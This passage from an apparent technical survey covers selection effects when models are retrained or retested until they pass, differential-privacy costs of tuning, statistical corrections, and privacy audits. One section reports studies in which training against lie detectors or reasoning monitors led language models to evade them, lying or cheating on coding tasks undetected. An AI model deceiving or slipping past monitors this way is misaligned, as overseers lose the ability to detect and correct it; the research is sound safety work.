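The formula for retraining also assumes that the developer never uses a model that failed. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared two rules for when the current program and all its proposed replacements fail. Keeping the current program left an unsafe program running in 14 of 432 cases, while returning to the original program, which was known to be correct, left none.

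### Why random stopping does not reduce the failure probability

Drawing the number of runs at random limits the growth of ε to a factor of two or three under pure differential privacy, but it has almost no effect on the failure probability. Let f(u) = E[u^K] again be the average of u^K over the random number of runs K. The chance that all the runs are sound is f(1 − p), so the worst-case chance of releasing a faulty model is 1 − f(1 − p). With p = 1% and an average of 20 runs, the figures are:

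| Number of runs | Worst-case chance that the best is faulty |
|---|---|
| Exactly 20 | 18.2% |
| Poisson, mean 20 | 18.1% |
| Geometric, mean 20 | 16.8% |
| Logarithmic, mean 20 | 14.3% |

The small reductions come from searches that happen to be short, and short searches also find worse models on average. Keeping the number of training runs secret protects privacy, but it does not make a faulty model any less faulty.

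The privacy parameter δ behaves like a failure probability, and the theorems show the same growth. Papernot and Steinke treat a run with parameters ε₀ and δ₀ as if it began with a coin toss. With probability 1 − δ₀ the run satisfies the ε₀ bound, and with probability δ₀ it has no guarantee. The bound applies to the release if all K runs satisfy the ε₀ bound, which has probability f(1 − δ₀). The δ of the whole procedure is therefore 1 − f(1 − δ₀), the expression above with δ₀ in place of p.

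For a Poisson number of runs with mean μ, this is 1 − e^(−μδ₀), or slightly less than μδ₀. The rest of the privacy loss grows much more slowly. With ε₀ = 0.1, raising the average number of runs from 20 to 2,000 increases Papernot and Steinke's bound on the Rényi loss from 0.42 to 0.90 and makes δ almost 100 times as large.

The same division appears when the number of runs is fixed. *The Target-Charging Technique for Privacy Accounting across Interactive Computations* (2023) considers running m private algorithms once each and releasing the best result. If the developer accepts an additional δ, the total ε is on the order of ε · ln(1/δ) and does not depend on m. This matches the lower bound from Liu and Talwar's second example up to a constant factor. But the δs of the m algorithms still add up. If each of 1,000 algorithms has a δ of one in a million, together they add one in a thousand to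 the total δ.

Liu and Talwar's bounds grow faster. For retraining until a pass, with a chance γ of giving up after each failed run, δ increases by a factor of 3e^(2ε+ε₀)/γ, where ε₀ is now the small extra privacy loss from capping the number of runs. With ε = 1, ε₀ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1%, the factor is about 22,000, so a δ of one in a million becomes 2.2%. For random stopping with at most T runs, the total δ is √(2δ₁)·T + δ₂, where δ₁ belongs to a single run and δ₂ covers the chance of reaching the cap. With an average of 20 runs, a cap of 277 and a δ₁ of one in a million, the total is 39%, too large to be a useful guarantee. Liu and Talwar did not try to optimize this bound, and the later result by Koskela and colleagues reduces the total to 20 in a million.

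A developer can usually offset the growth of δ. With Gaussian noise, making the δ of a single run ten times smaller requires only a slightly larger ε, as in the earlier worked case. The developer can't reduce a failure probability by increasing a second parameter, so they need a training method that produces fewer faulty models or a test that catches more of them.

### Testing finished models and training on the test

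In 2025, Matt MacDermott used the retraining calculation to argue that a test for misalignment is much more valuable for checking finished models than as part of training. The 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes his argument. Suppose 90% of the training ideas on a developer's list produce misaligned models, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, discards it if it fails, and repeats.

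In the notation above, p = 90%, a = 10% and b = 90%. Each run has a 9% chance of producing an aligned model that passes and a 9% chance of producing a misaligned model that passes, so the released model has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer needs between five and six runs on average.

The developer could instead add a penalty to the training objective whenever the model fails the test. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that every misaligned model that fails has almost the same weights as a misaligned model that passes. Training can then remove the penalty by moving from the model that fails to the one that passes. Nearly all models pass, whether they are aligned or not, and the chance that the released model is aligned stays at about 10%.

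MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. Someone would probably find one by asking passers-by to translate a sentence, but advertising a large prize for the translation would attract people who had looked it up.

Experiments show that training on a test doesn't always ruin it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes a study by the research organization FAR, which used a lie detector to label examples for training a language model. With a weak detector, which caught fewer than about 70% of lies, one training method produced models that evaded the detector and lied more than 85% of the time. Models lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, when training strongly pushed them to stay close to an honest starting model, or when FAR used a different training method. But in an OpenAI experiment, training against a monitor of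 the model's written reasoning taught the model to cheat on coding tasks without making it obvious in that reasoning.

#### A low base rate

One objection to MacDermott's argument is that aligned models may be much rarer, and tests much weaker, than the example assumes. If only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing improves the odds from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99, so the released model is aligned about 2% of the time. MacDermott accepts this but suggests combining several tests. If their errors were independent, each test of this strength would double the odds, so it would take seven to make an aligned model more likely than not. But a misaligned model that can fool one test may well be able to fool the others, and seven tests would then help much less.

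#### Attempts that succeed or fail together

MacDermott's calculation also treats the training ideas as independent draws. Critics replied that ideas from the same research community, trained on similar data, are likely to succeed or fail together. An extreme version is easy to calculate. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does, with the same test as before. The chance that the released model is aligned now depends on how many runs failed first:

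| Failed runs before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One | 10% |
| Two | 1.2% |

A developer who keeps training will eventually get a pass in either case, so averaged over all searches, the released model is aligned only 10% of the time. Each failure is evidence that all the ideas are bad, so the test stays useful only if the developer counts the failures and gives up after too many. The failures could be ignored if the runs were independent and the rates were known. MacDermott agreed that retraining helps only when some of the ideas work and others do not.

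#### Training that also improves the models

A published response to MacDermott disputes the conclusion that keeping the test out of training is always better. For any training method, the odds that a passing model is aligned are

(b/a) · (1 − p)/p.

Training on the test usually makes b/a worse, but it may also make aligned models more common. If it raises their share from 10% to 60% but makes the test useless, the released model is aligned 60% of the time, compared with 50% for retraining. If it raises their share only to 30%, retraining is better. Bayes' rule holds in both cases. The disagreement is about the values of p, a and b, which developers would have to measure.

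The response also argues that developers can afford to discard only a few expensive runs. It recommends using a good test on cheap throwaway runs to learn which training ideas work, not only to filter finished models. This changes the recipe in response to test results, which carries the risks described above, but it can lower p for every later run.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes training on some tests and reserving others for the finished model, and it stresses that the two groups should have different weaknesses. If a reserved test detects a problem, the chance that the next attempt succeeds depends on how far back the developer restarts training and how much they learned from the failure.

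### Evaluating the training process instead of the model

Another option is to test the training procedure instead of relying on a test of one finished model. In the talk *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*, OpenAI safety researcher Kalai (2025) proposes treating the training process as a program and running it in many simulated environments. Each environment has its own synthetic training data, simulated actors and rule for deciding whether the resulting model failed. A failure could be unfair treatment of a group or an AI takeover, and the simulation can continue to consequences too dangerous to observe in reality.

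The guarantee is statistical. If the process fails in a fraction p of environments, the probability of seeing no failures in n independently drawn environments is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, this probability falls below 5% at n = 299. After 299 environments without a failure, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the process fails in fewer than 1% of environments from the same distribution.

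Kalai acknowledges that the real world has to be a plausible sample from that distribution, and that the simulations may be too strict or too simple. The proposal also takes a lot of compute, because every environment needs its own training run. But when only one model is tested, the result depends on how accurately a single simulation matches reality, and a broad range of simulations is more likely to reveal a problem.

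Selection can weaken this guarantee in two ways. First, the developer may evaluate a process that trains one model, but then train 20 in the real world and release the one that scores highest. The failure probability stays at 1% if faults depend only on the environment, because all 20 models share them, but it can rise to 18% if faults depend only on the random numbers in each run.

The developer can avoid this by including the selection in the process. Each simulation would then train 20 models and apply the same selection rule, so the guarantee would cover the selected model. This requires 5,980 training runs instead of 299. It also requires a selection rule that the developer can write as code, because a choice based on informal judgement would be hard to reproduce in a simulation.

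Second, the developer may try several processes and keep one that has no failures. A process with a true failure probability of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 environments. If the developer tries 20 such processes and they fail independently, the chance that at least one has no failures is 64%. The 95% confidence applies to a process chosen before the evaluation, so it also doesn't apply to one that the developer revised after seeing which simulations it failed. Testing the final process on new simulations would restore the guarantee, as would the statistical corrections in the next section.

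### Retesting one model until it passes

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and repeat the test with new prompts. Suppose the rule allows at most 5 violations in 500 prompts, and the model violates the policy on 2% of prompts, independently. The expected number of violations is 10, so the model should usually fail. The number varies by chance, however, and the probability of 5 or fewer is

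Σ C(500, i) · 0.02^i · 0.98^(500−i), summed over i from 0 to 5,

where C(500, i) is the number of ways to choose i prompts out of 500. This comes to 6.5%. If t is the chance of passing one test, the chance of passing at least one of k tests is 1 − (1 − t)^k. For ten tests it is 49%.

| True violation rate | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing within ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95.8% | Over 99.9% |
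| 1% | 61.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.5% | 23.9% | 93.5% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 49% |
| 3% | 0.25% | 2.5% |

A single test distinguishes fairly well between a model with a 0.5% violation rate and one with a 1.5% rate. If the developer can test each model ten times and report only a pass, both almost always pass. A model with a 3% rate still fails nearly every time, so retesting mostly benefits models that are moderately over the limit.

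The number of independent attempts made no difference with retraining, because the developer discarded each model that failed, but it matters a great deal with retesting, because the same model gets another chance each time. Suppose 1% of runs produce a model with a 2% violation rate, and the others produce models with a 0.5% rate. After one test, the formula for a passing model gives a 0.07% chance that it is one of the bad ones. If each model can take the test up to ten times, the chance is 0.5%. With unlimited tests, every model eventually passes, and the chance returns to 1%, the same as with no test.

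These figures assume that every attempt uses new prompts. If the developer reuses the same 500 prompts and samples new answers, the table still applies to a model with a 2% chance of a violation on every prompt, because each attempt is an independent draw. But a model that always violates the policy on the same 10 of those prompts fails every time, and could pass only with new prompts.

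## Statistical corrections that keep a guarantee valid after selection

A developer estimates a finished model's failure rate from a sample of cases, so the measured rate differs from the true one by chance. When the developer tests many models and keeps the one with the lowest measured rate, part of that model's advantage is usually luck. Statistical corrections allow for this luck by making the test stricter. They require no assumption about how often training produces a faulty model.

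### Dividing the permitted error

Suppose a model's true failure rate is R, and the developer measures a rate of R̂ on n independent test cases. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measurement is too optimistic by a margin t or more:

Pr[R ≥ R̂ + t] ≤ e^(−2nt²).

Let β be the chance of error the developer permits. Setting the right-hand side equal to β gives t = √(ln(1/β)/(2n)). With 10,000 test cases and β = 5%, the margin t is 1.2 percentage points. If the model fails on 3% of the test cases, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the model's true failure rate is below 4.2%.

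The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error probability β equally among the N models, so that each model's upper bound on its failure rate has at most a β/N chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one of the N bounds is wrong is then at most the sum of these chances, β. If every bound is right, so is the bound for the chosen model, even if the developer chose it for its low failure rate on the same test cases. The models need not be independent, but the developer must fix the list of models without using the test cases.

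The margin becomes √(ln(N/β)/(2n)), which grows slowly with N:

| Models compared | Margin with 10,000 test cases | Test cases needed for a margin of 1.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 points | 10,000 |
| 20 | 1.7 points | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 33,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 points | 56,100 |

The same division corrects the earlier calculation for Kalai's simulated environments. If 20 processes each had a 1% failure probability, at least one would probably pass all 299 environments. Dividing the 5% permitted error by 20 raises the requirement to 597 environments without a failure.

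### A certificate for a model chosen from 1,000 combinations

Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026) use this correction in *From Privacy to Generalization* to certify the error rates of neural networks from their training data alone. They train a network with DP-SGD and centre a probability distribution over models, the prior, on its weights. They then adjust this distribution to fit the data better. Their upper bound on the true error depends on the training error, how far the adjusted distribution has moved from the prior, and the max-information of the DP-SGD run. Max-information measures how strongly the run's output depends on its data, and privacy helps by limiting that dependence.

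The researchers allow up to 100 combinations of clipping limit, learning rate and number of passes through the data, and 10 values for the variance of the prior. They choose among these 1,000 possibilities by looking at the resulting certificates, so they divide a total permitted error of 5% as follows:

- The max-information bounds get 4.5%, or 0.045% for each of the 100 training settings.
- The bounds on true error get 0.25%, or 2.5 in a million for each of the 1,000 combinations.
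- The estimates of training error, which come from randomly sampled models, get the remaining 0.25%, again split 1,000 ways.

The second division adds ln(1,000), about 6.9, to a sum that the bound divides by the number of training examples. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image-classification dataset, this adds 0.00014 to a term that ranges from 0.029 to 0.074. Dividing the first share also makes the max-information bounds somewhat larger.

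The certificates remain loose for other reasons. For a network with 13.2 million weights, the training error on CIFAR-10 was 64.8% and the certified limit was 75.7%, while random guessing gives 90%. Lampert and colleagues call such bounds necessarily conservative and warn practitioners against using them as a guide. They report averages over three random seeds. Someone who released the best of the three would have to divide the allowed failure probability among 3,000 candidates instead of 1,000.

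The correction keeps the error certificate valid, but it does not repair the privacy guarantee of the chosen DP-SGD run.

### Testing many settings at once

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turn this idea into a general procedure. It starts with a trained model that has an adjustable setting, such as the confidence at which an image classifier reports an object. The developer sets a limit r on the failure rate and tests each candidate setting on fresh calibration data:

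1. For each setting, the developer assumes that the true failure rate is above r.
2. They calculate a p-value, which bounds the chance of a measured rate this low if that assumption is true.
3. They accept the settings whose p-values are small enough, using a rule that keeps the chance of accepting any bad setting below β.

The developer may then use any accepted setting, and may use the same calibration data to choose it. If no setting passes, the procedure returns none.

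*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives the p-value from Hoeffding's inequality as e^(−2n(r − R̂)²), for n calibration cases and a measured rate R̂ below the limit r. With 10,000 calibration cases, a 5% limit and a 5% permitted error, a single setting passes if its measured rate is at most 3.8%. If the permitted error is divided equally among 1,000 settings, the cutoff is 2.8%. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a sharper inequality that accounts for the smaller random variation of low failure rates. It raises these cutoffs to about 4.5% and 4.1%, so testing 1,000 settings lowers the cutoff by 0.4 points instead of 1.

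A developer can avoid dividing the 5% error allowance among the settings by ranking them before looking at the calibration data. They test the most promising setting first, with the full 5%, and continue down the list until one fails. To accept any bad setting, the procedure must accept the first bad one on the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Unlike someone who retests until a pass, the developer must stop at the first failure, even if a good setting failed by bad luck. To reduce the risk of stopping too early, the developer can start at several points in the list and divide the allowance among them.

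The error β can also be split unequally, which helps when the number of attempts is unknown. If attempt j gets β/(j(j + 1)), the shares never add up to more than β, however many attempts there are. The margin for the 1,000th attempt is then 2.9 points, compared with 2.2 if the developer had planned for exactly 1,000 attempts with equal shares.

### When earlier results shape the next model

These corrections can fail if the developer uses test results to design the next model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrate this with random data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% accuracy on new data. They kept attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both sets and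 had the same sign, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out set was over 63%.

Correcting for 10,000 classifiers listed in advance would give a margin of only 2.5 points, far less than the 13-point error. Each attribute's small correlation in the held-out data was due to chance, and the final classifier combined hundreds of these correlations.

One repair is to count every model the developer might have built. After k yes-or-no answers there are 2^k possible histories, and each could lead to a different next model. For 1,000 models tested one after another on 10,000 cases, dividing the allowed probability of error among all these possibilities gives a margin of about 19 points. Dwork and colleagues point out that far fewer histories are possible if one of the two answers is rare. If the developer stops using the test set after five failures, the margin for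 up to 1,000 models is about 4.4 points.

If a developer stops at the first pass, the history is even simpler, because every earlier answer was "fail". If they learn nothing else from the test, dividing the error among the N planned attempts is enough, even if they change the recipe after each failure. But if they see scores or read the failed cases, there are many more possible histories. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng et al., 2022) describes a related way to test updates to a released model, by rounding test results to a grid and dividing the error among the updates.

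For numerical answers, Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm named Thresholdout that stands between the developer and the held-out set. For each model the developer asks about, it does the following:

1. It compares the model's average score on the training set with its average on the held-out set.
2. If the difference is below a threshold with added noise, it returns the training score. The developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
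3. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out score with added noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The proof uses differential privacy to ensure that the answers depend only weakly on any single held-out example. By the post-processing rule, the same is true of every model the developer designs from those answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of models that overfit the training set grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit on overfitting models as a weakness and proposes an alternative that also covers a wider range of hypotheses.

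The proved version of Thresholdout needs about 69 million held-out examples for 1,000 questions, a tolerance of 5 points, a permitted error of 5% and a budget of ten. In their experiment, Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 examples and set the threshold and noise below the levels that the proof requires, so the proof does not cover their results. Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting, and it still found a good classifier when 20 attributes carried a weak real signal.

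Random stopping can protect a test set, though it does little to prevent the release of a faulty model. Liu and Talwar note that if a differentially private algorithm scores each option, an analyst can choose among any number of options and lose about as much statistical validity as by asking one question.

### A test set used once

A developer can avoid most of these calculations by doing the whole search on validation data and testing only the selected model on a fresh test set. The margin for 10,000 test cases is then 1.2 points, however many models the developer trained and even if earlier results shaped later models.

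The developer cannot use the data reserved for the final test to choose a model. Suppose there are 20,000 cases. Using all of them both to choose among 1,000 models and to certify the winner gives a margin of 1.6 points, while keeping half for a single final test gives 1.2 points. With a permitted error of 5%, an even split gives the smaller margin whenever there are more than 20 models. But the developer then chooses from noisier scores and may pick a slightly worse model.

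If the winner fails, the developer needs a new test set for the next attempt. This prevents the next model from being fitted to the old test cases, but it does not correct for the number of attempts. If every model is over the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing on new data, 14 attempts give a 51% chance that at least one passes. The developer still has to divide the permitted error among the attempts.

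### Repeated calls to an algorithm that can refuse

Seldonian algorithms build a single final test into training and return "No Solution Found" if the candidate model fails it. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) keeps separate data for this test. In its regression examples, the algorithm uses 20% of the data to find one candidate that it predicts will be accurate and pass the test, then runs the test on the other 80%.

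The algorithm tests only one candidate because testing more would multiply the chance of error. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) explains that checking two decision rules on the same data can double the chance of accepting a bad one. The 2019 supplement gives the general limit. If an algorithm may return any solution that passes its own test at error level β, the chance of returning an unsafe one can be as high as β times the number of possible solutions, up to 100%.

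Refusals can be frequent. In a simulated hiring problem, the researchers limited the difference between two groups' average prediction errors to 0.1, with a permitted error of 5%. The version based on Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 past applicants to return a solution more than half the time. The version based on Student's t-test, which relies on an approximation, needed about 10,000.

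A user who gets "No Solution Found" may want to change the random seed and try again. Each call is allowed a 5% chance of returning an unsafe solution, so the bound on the chance that at least one of k calls on the same data does so is 5k%, which reaches 100% at 20 calls. If every candidate is unsafe and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 calls returns an unsafe solution is 64%. If the user also adjusts the settings after studying the safety data, even the 5% bound for the next call no longer holds.

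The tutorial on Seldonian algorithms in UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* requires new safety data after the algorithm refuses to return a solution, and lists safe reuse of the old data as an open problem. New data restore the 5% bound for each call, but the error probabilities still add up over repeated calls. To keep the total at 5% over 20 calls, each call must use an error level of 0.25%, which makes the Hoeffding margin about 41% wider.

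### The drug-testing rule

Drug manufacturers face the same temptation when a sample from a batch fails a quality test, because they could repeat the test until it passes, which the industry calls "testing into compliance". In guidance on out-of-specification results, first finalized in 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration tells them to investigate the failure before deciding what to do with the batch. If they find a laboratory error, a retest can replace the original result. Otherwise, a later pass does not cancel the failure, and they must consider all the results when making the decision. They must also set the maximum number of retests in advance and may not change it in response to the results.

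The rule makes a large difference in the earlier example of a test that allows 5 violations in 500 prompts. If a developer may ignore a failure and try once more, the chance that a model with a true violation rate of 2% passes rises from 6.5% to about 13%. If the developer must instead count the violations from both tests against a limit of 10 in 1,000, the chance stays below 8%.

### Wrong measurements and missing attempts

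These corrections account for chance error in the test, but they cannot detect that the test measures the wrong thing. If an automated grader misses half of all violations, a model with a true violation rate of 4% will have a measured rate of about 2%, and adding test cases will only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. The corrections also assume that the test cases resemble those the model will meet in use. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. Selecting for low measured rates can make these problems worse, because it favours models whose violations the grader misses.

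The corrections also depend on counting every attempt. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models but reports only 20, and divides a total permitted error of 5% by 20. Each bound then has an error level of 0.25%, which adds up to 250% across the 1,000 models instead of the intended 5%. If each bound failed 0.25% of the time, independently, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 92%. The count must include abandoned runs, changed pass thresholds and, if their results influenced the choice, models that other teams scored on the same test set. With a fresh test set, the developer does not need to count the training runs, but outsiders still have to trust that nobody used the set before.

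## Privacy attacks on models chosen by tuning

The theorems on random stopping give upper bounds on how much a tuned model can reveal. Researchers run attack experiments, called privacy audits, to find out how much an attacker can actually learn. These audits give a lower bound on the true ε.

### How a privacy audit works

An audit uses two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, where D′ contains one extra record called a canary. It then plays a guessing game:

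1. A trainer flips a coin to choose D or D′ and trains on it.
2. An attacker examines the output and guesses whether the canary was in the data.
3. The trainer and attacker repeat this many times with new random numbers.
4. The auditor works out the false positive rate FP (how often the attacker reports a canary that was absent) and the false negative rate FN (how often the attacker misses one that was present).

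The attacker reports a canary with probability 1 − FN on D′ and FP on D. If the procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private, 1 − FN is therefore at most e^ε · FP + δ. The same argument applies with the datasets swapped, so

ε ≥ max{ln((1 − δ − FN)/FP), ln((1 − δ − FP)/FN)}.

Suppose the trainer uses each dataset 1,000 times, and the attacker makes 50 false reports and misses the canary 400 times. The error rates are 5% and 40%, which gives an ε of about 2.5. To allow for chance, the auditor replaces these rates with upper confidence limits of 6.5% and 43.1%. The auditor can then conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least 2.2.

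This result would refute a claim that ε is 2, but an audit result of 1.5 would not have confirmed it. The true ε has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every possible attack, while an audit tests only one pair with a few attacks, so a low result may only mean that the attacks were weak.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that auditors using strong attacks on single runs of DP-SGD can get within about 30% of the proved ε under a broad range of assumptions about the attacker.

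Audits also have a selection problem. An attacker usually computes a number from the model and guesses that a canary was in the training data if the number is above some threshold. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) found that many auditors try several thresholds on the same results and report the one that gives the highest ε. In the example above, correcting for 100 thresholds by dividing the permitted error among them would lower the result from 2.2 to about 1.9. In the paper's reanalysis of earlier audits, the uncorrected lower bounds exceeded the proved ε up to four times as often as their stated confidence allowed. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% smaller. An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing the threshold on a separate part of the results.

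### Auditing a whole search

*Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* applies this method to tuning. In each round of the game, the trainer draws a random number, trains that many models and releases the best. The number follows the logarithmic distribution with a mean of about 21, so an audit of 2,000 rounds takes roughly 43,000 training runs.

The researchers trained image classifiers on 5,000 examples from each of three datasets: Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) and SVHN (house numbers). Each run used a randomly chosen clipping limit, learning rate and number of steps, but all runs had the same ε. Every step used all the training data, so random batches gave no extra protection.

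The attacker sees every noisy gradient and checkpoint of the winning run, which is far more than a developer normally releases. If the canary was in the data, these gradients should point slightly more in the direction of the canary's gradient. The attacker averages this alignment over all the steps and compares the average with a threshold.

The new element in tuning is the score, because it determines which run the attacker sees. The attacker may also be able to manipulate it, or use its value when guessing. The study therefore tests three levels of attacker:

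- **Ordinary training and scoring.** The training data are normal, and the score is the model's performance on an untouched validation set.
- **Manipulated scoring.** The training data are normal, but the attacker picks a score that should favour runs affected by the canary. It measures either how well the model fits the canary or how far one particular weight has moved.
- **Empty dataset with manipulated scoring.** D contains no records and D′ contains only the canary, so no other gradients obscure its effect.

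The canary can be natural or constructed. A natural canary is a real image from a different dataset, such as a handwritten digit among pictures of clothing. For a constructed canary, the attacker chooses the gradient directly, giving it the largest norm that clipping allows and making it nonzero for only one weight.

The table gives the results for constructed canaries at δ = 10⁻⁵. The ranges span the datasets and both ways of guessing, with and without the score.

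| Proved ε of one run | General bound for tuning | Ordinary training and scoring | Manipulated scoring | Empty dataset, manipulated scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 0.54–0.88 | 0.52–1.11 | 1.17–1.19 |
| 2 | 3.59 | 0.99–1.41 | 0.91–1.19 | 2.09–2.36 |
| 4 | 6.79 | 1.91–2.13 | 1.74–1.99 | 4.28–4.68 |

In the ordinary setting, the attacker always demonstrated less leakage than the proved ε of a single run allows. The leakage measured with natural canaries was also clearly below this ε whenever the training data were normal. When the dataset was empty, the measured leakage exceeded this ε in every case with the constructed canary and in almost every case with a natural canary.

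The strongest attack reached only 58% to 69% of the general bound from Papernot and Steinke's theorem. Part of this gap exists because the theorem's bound is loose. The trade-off curve gives tighter bounds of 1.55, 2.92 and 5.70, and the attack reached 72% to 82% of those.

### Why manipulating the score helped so little

With normal training data, manipulating the score made hardly any difference, and at an ε of 2 or 4 the results were slightly lower than with ordinary scoring. Using the score as an extra clue didn't help either. According to the study, the attacker's main measurement comes from the winning run, so it already reflects any effect of the score on which run won.

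The study also notes that a score is computed from a private model, so by the post-processing rule it is just as private as the model. An earlier version of the study compared the distributions of the winners' scores with and without the canary and found no significant difference.

This argument is incomplete, because selection can amplify small differences between runs, as in the same study's worst-case example. But that example requires a particular ranking of the outputs, and the attacker has to find a comparable ranking for real models. The varying hyperparameters may also have obscured the canary's effect, since a run with a high learning rate can change the chosen weight a lot without any canary and be selected for that reason.

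Some rankings leak more than others. The study proves that the worst-case score has no ties, since breaking ties at random adds uncertainty. But infinitely many scores have no ties, and nobody knows which is worst. In a simplified version of the game with a single-run ε of 2, ranking the outputs from lowest to highest gave a lower bound of 2.21. Reversing the order within one interval reduced the bound to 2.01.

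### Whether tuning really leaks more than one run

The strongest attack exceeded the single-run figure by only 5% to 19%, a margin small enough for selection bias in the audit to matter. The audit procedure includes trying several guessing strategies on the same output to find the highest ε, and the study describes no correction for this.

The simplified game gives cleaner evidence. It replaces each training run with one draw from a normal distribution, whose mean is slightly higher if the canary is present. The search releases the highest draw. Because the game involves no neural network, the researchers could simulate it ten million times. With an average of about 21 runs, the lower bounds were 1.17, 2.17 and 3.93 for single-run ε values of 1, 2 and 4. The last bound is below 4, so this simulation did not show extra leakage at that level. When the number of runs followed a geometric distribution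 with mean 100, the bound was 4.32.

This game can also be solved exactly. For a single-run ε of 4, the means with and without the canary are 0.925 standard deviations apart. The most revealing outputs are extremely high draws. On either dataset, a search is about 21 times as likely to release such a draw as a single run is to produce it. The search's ε is therefore 4.6, the value a single run would have at a δ about 21 times smaller. Single-run ε values of 1 and 2 rise to about 1.2 and 2.3 under the search.

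Selecting the best run therefore leaks more than a single run does when the score tracks the canary perfectly. The simulated bound of 3.93 is lower than 4.6 because the most revealing draws are so rare that even ten million games contain only a few.

### Attacks that see only the final model

*Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic attacker, who can query the released model but cannot see its training. The paper studied large pretrained image classifiers that a developer fine-tunes with differential privacy on a small sensitive dataset.

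The attacker trains many "shadow models" on similar data, half of them with a particular record and half without, then checks which group's confidence on that record is closer to the released model's. This works best if the shadow models use the same hyperparameters as the released model. Pradhan and colleagues found that an attacker who doesn't know those hyperparameters can search for settings that produce a similar distribution of outputs, and that the resulting attack is almost as accurate. Keeping the chosen settings secret therefore gives little protection against this attack.

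They then compared two ways of tuning. In one, the developer chose the hyperparameters on the data used for the final private training run, without accounting for the extra privacy loss. In the other, the developer chose them on a separate dataset from the same population. The attacks were not significantly more successful in the first case.

This comparison isolates the effect of tuning on the private data because it uses the same kind of attack on both groups of models. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* instead compares its attacks on tuned models with the proved ε of a single run. For example, if the same attack on an untuned model had demonstrated an ε of 1.5, a result of 2 after tuning would be an increase, even though it is below the proved value of 4.

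But finding no significant difference does not show that no difference exists. The attacks also target ordinary records, whereas differential privacy has to protect the most exposed person in the data.

### Language models

Auditing a language model by training it thousands of times would take far too much compute. Dorseuil and colleagues describe a method that needs only one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries and includes each one in the training data with probability one half. The attacker guesses which were included, and the number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε. The theorem behind this method applies to any differentially private procedure, so in principle an auditor could use the method on a complete tuning search that runs only once.

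Such audits of language models can give very low estimates of ε. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses identifiers that already occur in training text as canaries. For a one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with DP-SGD at a stated ε of 5, one configuration gave an average estimate of 0.086 over four random seeds. An audit with an estimate this far below the stated value could not detect the extra privacy loss from tuning, because the estimate could still be close to zero even if tuning doubled the true ε to 10.

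Tuning can also make a model reveal more without changing the proved ε. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) studies language models fine-tuned with DP-SGD and finds that models with the same ε can differ in how much they reveal in practice. The usual advice for a fixed ε is to use larger batches, more training steps and a higher learning rate, which improves performance but worsens measured privacy. A developer who searches for the best score will therefore tend to pick settings that leak more. The proved bound still holds, but the chosen model may be closer to it than a typical model from the search. The study recommends considering measured privacy, alongside performance and ε, when choosing hyperparameters.

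### Is it safe to ignore the cost of tuning?

*Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* tests whether the ε proved for a single run still holds for a model chosen by tuning. In its most realistic audit, the attacker learned less than that ε allows, which suggests that reporting only the single-run ε is safe. The result from Pradhan and colleagues suggests the same. But its strongest audit found more leakage than the single-run ε allows, so the study concludes that reporting only that figure is not rigorous.

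For the image classifiers that the researchers tested, the realistic experiments support the claim that known attacks on the released model have little success. A differential privacy guarantee also covers attackers with unusual knowledge and attacks that nobody has invented yet. One valid counterexample therefore rules out the single-run ε as a general bound on tuning, even if many realistic attacks fail.

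The favourable audit also covers only random stopping, whereas developers often fix the number of runs in advance. If the developer in the simplified game always makes exactly 21 runs, each with an ε of 4, then 2.7% of searches without the canary have a highest draw below 1, compared with only 1.6 per million searches with it. An attacker who sees a highest draw that low can be almost certain that the canary was absent. The log ratio of the two probabilities is 9.7, so the true ε is at least that large, compared with 4.6 when the number of runs is random and secret.

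## Studies of repeated training and repeated scoring

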